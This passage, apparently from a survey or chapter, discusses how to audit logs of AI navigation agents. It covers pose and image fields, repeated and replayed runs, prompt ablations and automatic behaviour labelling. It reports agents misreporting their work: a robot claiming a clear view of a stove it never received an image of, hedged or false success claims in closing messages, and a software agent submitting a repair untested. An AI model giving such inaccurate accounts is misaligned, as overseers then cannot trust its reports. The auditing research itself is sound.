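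Missing fields would weaken these conclusions. Without the poses, two identical images could mean that the robot was stuck or that the camera had frozen. Without the exact prompt, the auditor couldn't rule out that the model had also received a picture of the stove from an earlier visit.

A log with all the fields proves that the robot answered without receiving any image of the stove. It doesn't show why the robot wrote that it had a clear view. The model may have mistaken the fridge for a stove. It may have assumed it had moved past the fridge, because it had asked to. Or it may have learned to write a sentence like this before answering, since GPT-4o wrote the thoughts in ToolEQA's training data to fit steps that were already fixed.

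### Eight forward moves with the same view

Movements also fail in real runs, as at step 3. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* ran GPT-6-Astra on 100 route-following tasks, three times with medium reasoning effort and three times with the highest setting, "ultra". In one ultra run of task 176, the model requested eight forward moves, which should have taken the robot 2 metres, but the images before and after were identical pixel for pixel. The run later used up its 500 actions and ended 35.4 metres from the goal.

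The log shows that the view didn't change. A collision is the obvious explanation, but the paper is right not to treat identical images as proof of one. A recorded pose would have helped settle the question. The log also doesn't show that these eight moves caused the failure. In the three ultra runs of the full task set, the researchers found identical views before and after 11 of 1,103 batches of forward moves. Those 11 came from ten episodes, six of which still succeeded.

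The movement tool returns the number of actions executed, but no image or collision signal. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, which used the same kind of interface, this number matched the number requested even when something was blocking the robot. One robot got stuck at an open door at step 55 and stayed there until it stopped at step 192, while the log listed every forward move as executed. A real four-legged robot that was told to turn about 90 degrees turned only about 11 degrees, then started the next part of its route in the wrong direction. The result field therefore needs to contain the measured movement as well as the requested one.

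### What repeated runs reveal

Task 176 failed in all three ultra runs but succeeded in two of the three medium runs. The model can therefore complete the task, which the logs of the failed runs alone could not have shown. The results are only weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm, because if effort made no difference, two successes among six runs would both fall in the medium runs one time in five.

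GPT-6-Astra can follow the instruction, though not reliably, since it succeeded twice at the same setting as the run that ended beside a fire extinguisher, 12.3 metres from the goal. A reader who saw only the log of that run might likewise conclude that the model couldn't follow the instruction.

Over all six runs, the model completed 62 tasks every time, failed 8 every time and had mixed results on the other 30. Ultra runs averaged 18.7 failures each. Eight of these were on the tasks that the model always failed, so about 57 per cent of the failures in an average ultra run were on tasks that it completed at least once in the six runs.

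A single log of a failed run can't show whether the model fails the task every time or only sometimes, and the two cases call for different investigations. If the model always fails, it makes sense to look for an ambiguous instruction, a misleading landmark or a mistake in the benchmark. If it fails only sometimes, an investigator can compare the logs to find where the successful and failed runs first differ. That difference is only a starting point, because it may not have caused the failure. Three failures in a row don't prove that the model can't do the task, since a model with a 50 per cent chance of success would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

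### Eighteen failures and the label "gamble"

*Embodied Agents Take Control* sorts the 18 failures from its run of 100 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 into four types:

| Type of failure | Number | Median final distance from goal | Came within 3 m at some point | Claimed success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or branch | 7 | 10.1 m | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong place to stop | 5 | 3.6 m | 1 | 1 |
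| Search that kept widening | 4 | 16.3 m | 3 | 0 |
| Trapped by the geometry of the scan | 2 | 7.9 m | 0 | 0 |

A second table gives each run's "final belief", based on the agent's closing message. The label is "success" if the agent claims to have arrived, "failure" if it says the robot didn't reach the goal, and "gamble" if it hedges. Fifteen of the 18 runs are labelled "gamble", two "failure" and one "success". In one of the "gamble" runs, the agent wrote "I never actually saw a bathroom" and said it wasn't sure it had arrived.

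The label "gamble" describes only the wording of the message, although it suggests that the agent weighed the odds and took a chance. The agent may also have written the message after choosing to stop, in which case the stated doubt can't have affected that choice.

The paper concludes that the agent's stated confidence carries little information about success. That may be right, but the table covers only failures, and the conclusion also depends on how often successful runs ended with a hedge. Hedging would be a useful warning sign if 10 of the 82 successful runs had ended with one, but not if 68 had, because hedges would then be as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

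The audit shows why logs should include images. Claude Opus 5.5, running separately from the agent, first diagnosed each failure from the text alone. In a second pass, it checked the diagnoses against the stored images, frame by frame. It revised all 18, moving two failures to a different category and refining its account of how the other 16 had happened. The images also showed that the correct alternative had been in view in 14 of the 18 runs. No person independently checked either pass, and a model auditing a similar model may misread the same images in the same way.

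Logs can also give reason to doubt the scoring. In a separate run on Explore-EQA's multiple-choice questions, Opus 5.5 gave 19 answers that the benchmark marked wrong. The audit attributed six to the wrong room or object and three to misread images. In seven others, it found that the agent's answer was defensible given the stored views or that the question was ambiguous. In an object search, the agent stopped in front of a television, but the run counted as a failure because the benchmark's data had no label for that television.

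### Replaying a run

In a deterministic simulator, an auditor can use the starting state and the list of actions to recreate any pose or view missing from the log, including views the agent never requested. *Embodied Agents Take Control* replayed 600 object-search runs and used the recovered geometry and the stored images to check 89 stops that were more than 1 metre from an accepted viewing position.

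An auditor can also restore the state just before a decision and resample the model's choice, as in the tests of edited thoughts but without the edits. If the robot turned left and does so again in 45 of 50 resamples, the turn was typical of the model in that situation. If it turns left in only 15, chance played a large part in the original choice. The auditor can then simulate the rest of the episode after each new choice and compare how often left and right turns lead to success. Restarting the whole task reveals less about that decision, because the new run may never reach the same place.

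For resampling to work, the saved state has to include the simulator's state, the remaining step budget and everything the model received. The system in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* suits this well, because it builds a new request for every model reply and doesn't carry hidden reasoning over between requests. An agent that runs as one long session is harder to restore if the vendor's software decides which parts of the history to keep. The same study recorded a random seed of 0 but notes that this doesn't make the remote model deterministic.

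With a real robot, an auditor can repeat only the query to the model. The auditor can send the prompt from step 4 of the stove episode to the same model 50 times, if the vendor still offers it. But if the model replies with a different movement, the log has no image of where that movement would have led.

Putting the robot back at the start begins a new trial rather than replaying the old one. Two trials with the four-legged robot had the same start, instruction, doorway and target. In one, the robot went fully through the doorway before turning and reached the target. In the other, it turned too soon and caught its rear on the edge of the wall. The model may have chosen differently by chance, or slightly different movements may have given it different images.

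Repeating the query is still enough to test the explanations for the false claim about the stove. The auditor could change one thing in the step 4 prompt at a time and count how often the model claims a clear view. The results might be:

| Change to the prompt | Claims a clear view of the stove |
|---|---|
| None | 41 of 50 |
| Blank wall instead of the fridge and counter | 39 of 50 |
| Added note that the last forward move failed | 6 of 50 |
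| Added note about something irrelevant | 40 of 50 |

If the model makes the claim almost as often when there is no fridge in the picture, it can't be mistaking the fridge for a stove. To test this, the auditor would need to replace both copies of the fridge image, since the view didn't change after step 3. The note about the failed move nearly eliminates the claim and the irrelevant note doesn't, so the model was probably assuming that it had moved past the fridge. A simple remedy would be for the movement tool to report when the robot hasn't moved. If the claim had stayed at about 40 in every row, a learned habit would be the better explanation.

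### Reading many logs at once

Finding out whether the stove robot often claims to see things that aren't there would require reading far more logs than a person comfortably can. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a vocabulary for labelling logs automatically. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. A language model splits a log into turns, picks out phrases that indicate a behaviour, and gives each one a label with the supporting quotation.

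They applied the labels to 100 logs from each of three agents that work on software or mathematics. Two of the agents repair software, but "executing" made up 29.5 per cent of the labels for one and 17.3 per cent for the other. Such percentages could show an engineer that a new version of a robot looks around less before it answers, but not whether it should look around more.

The labels can also reveal a sequence of steps that might explain failures. In one failed software repair, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the test, and submitted the work anyway. Gao and colleagues then searched 32 logs for this sequence and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the sequence were unrelated to failure, at least four of the five cases would still fall among the failures about one time in six, so this is only a lead. In a robot's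 logs, the equivalent sequence would be a thought that mentions missing evidence, followed immediately by an answer.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the sub-actions. The language model's agreement with one of them was 0.74 for the broad actions and 0.71 for the sub-actions. The sentences came from research papers, though, and log entries are often messier.

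For exploring robots, the larger problem is that these labels come from text. The stove robot's sentence about the knobs could receive the label "conclude success from evidence" whether the robot was looking at the knobs or at a fridge. Software that labels a robot's logs would therefore also need to use the images and poses to check, for example, whether the object was in view and whether the robot had moved.

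*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* counted an episode as including a route adjustment only if the model reported a problem, its later actions changed, and the images supported a change of route or approach. In the three ultra runs, 16, 16 and 12 episodes met this standard, and 10, 6 and 7 of them succeeded. A count based on the text alone could also have included episodes in which the model announced a new route but the robot carried on as before.
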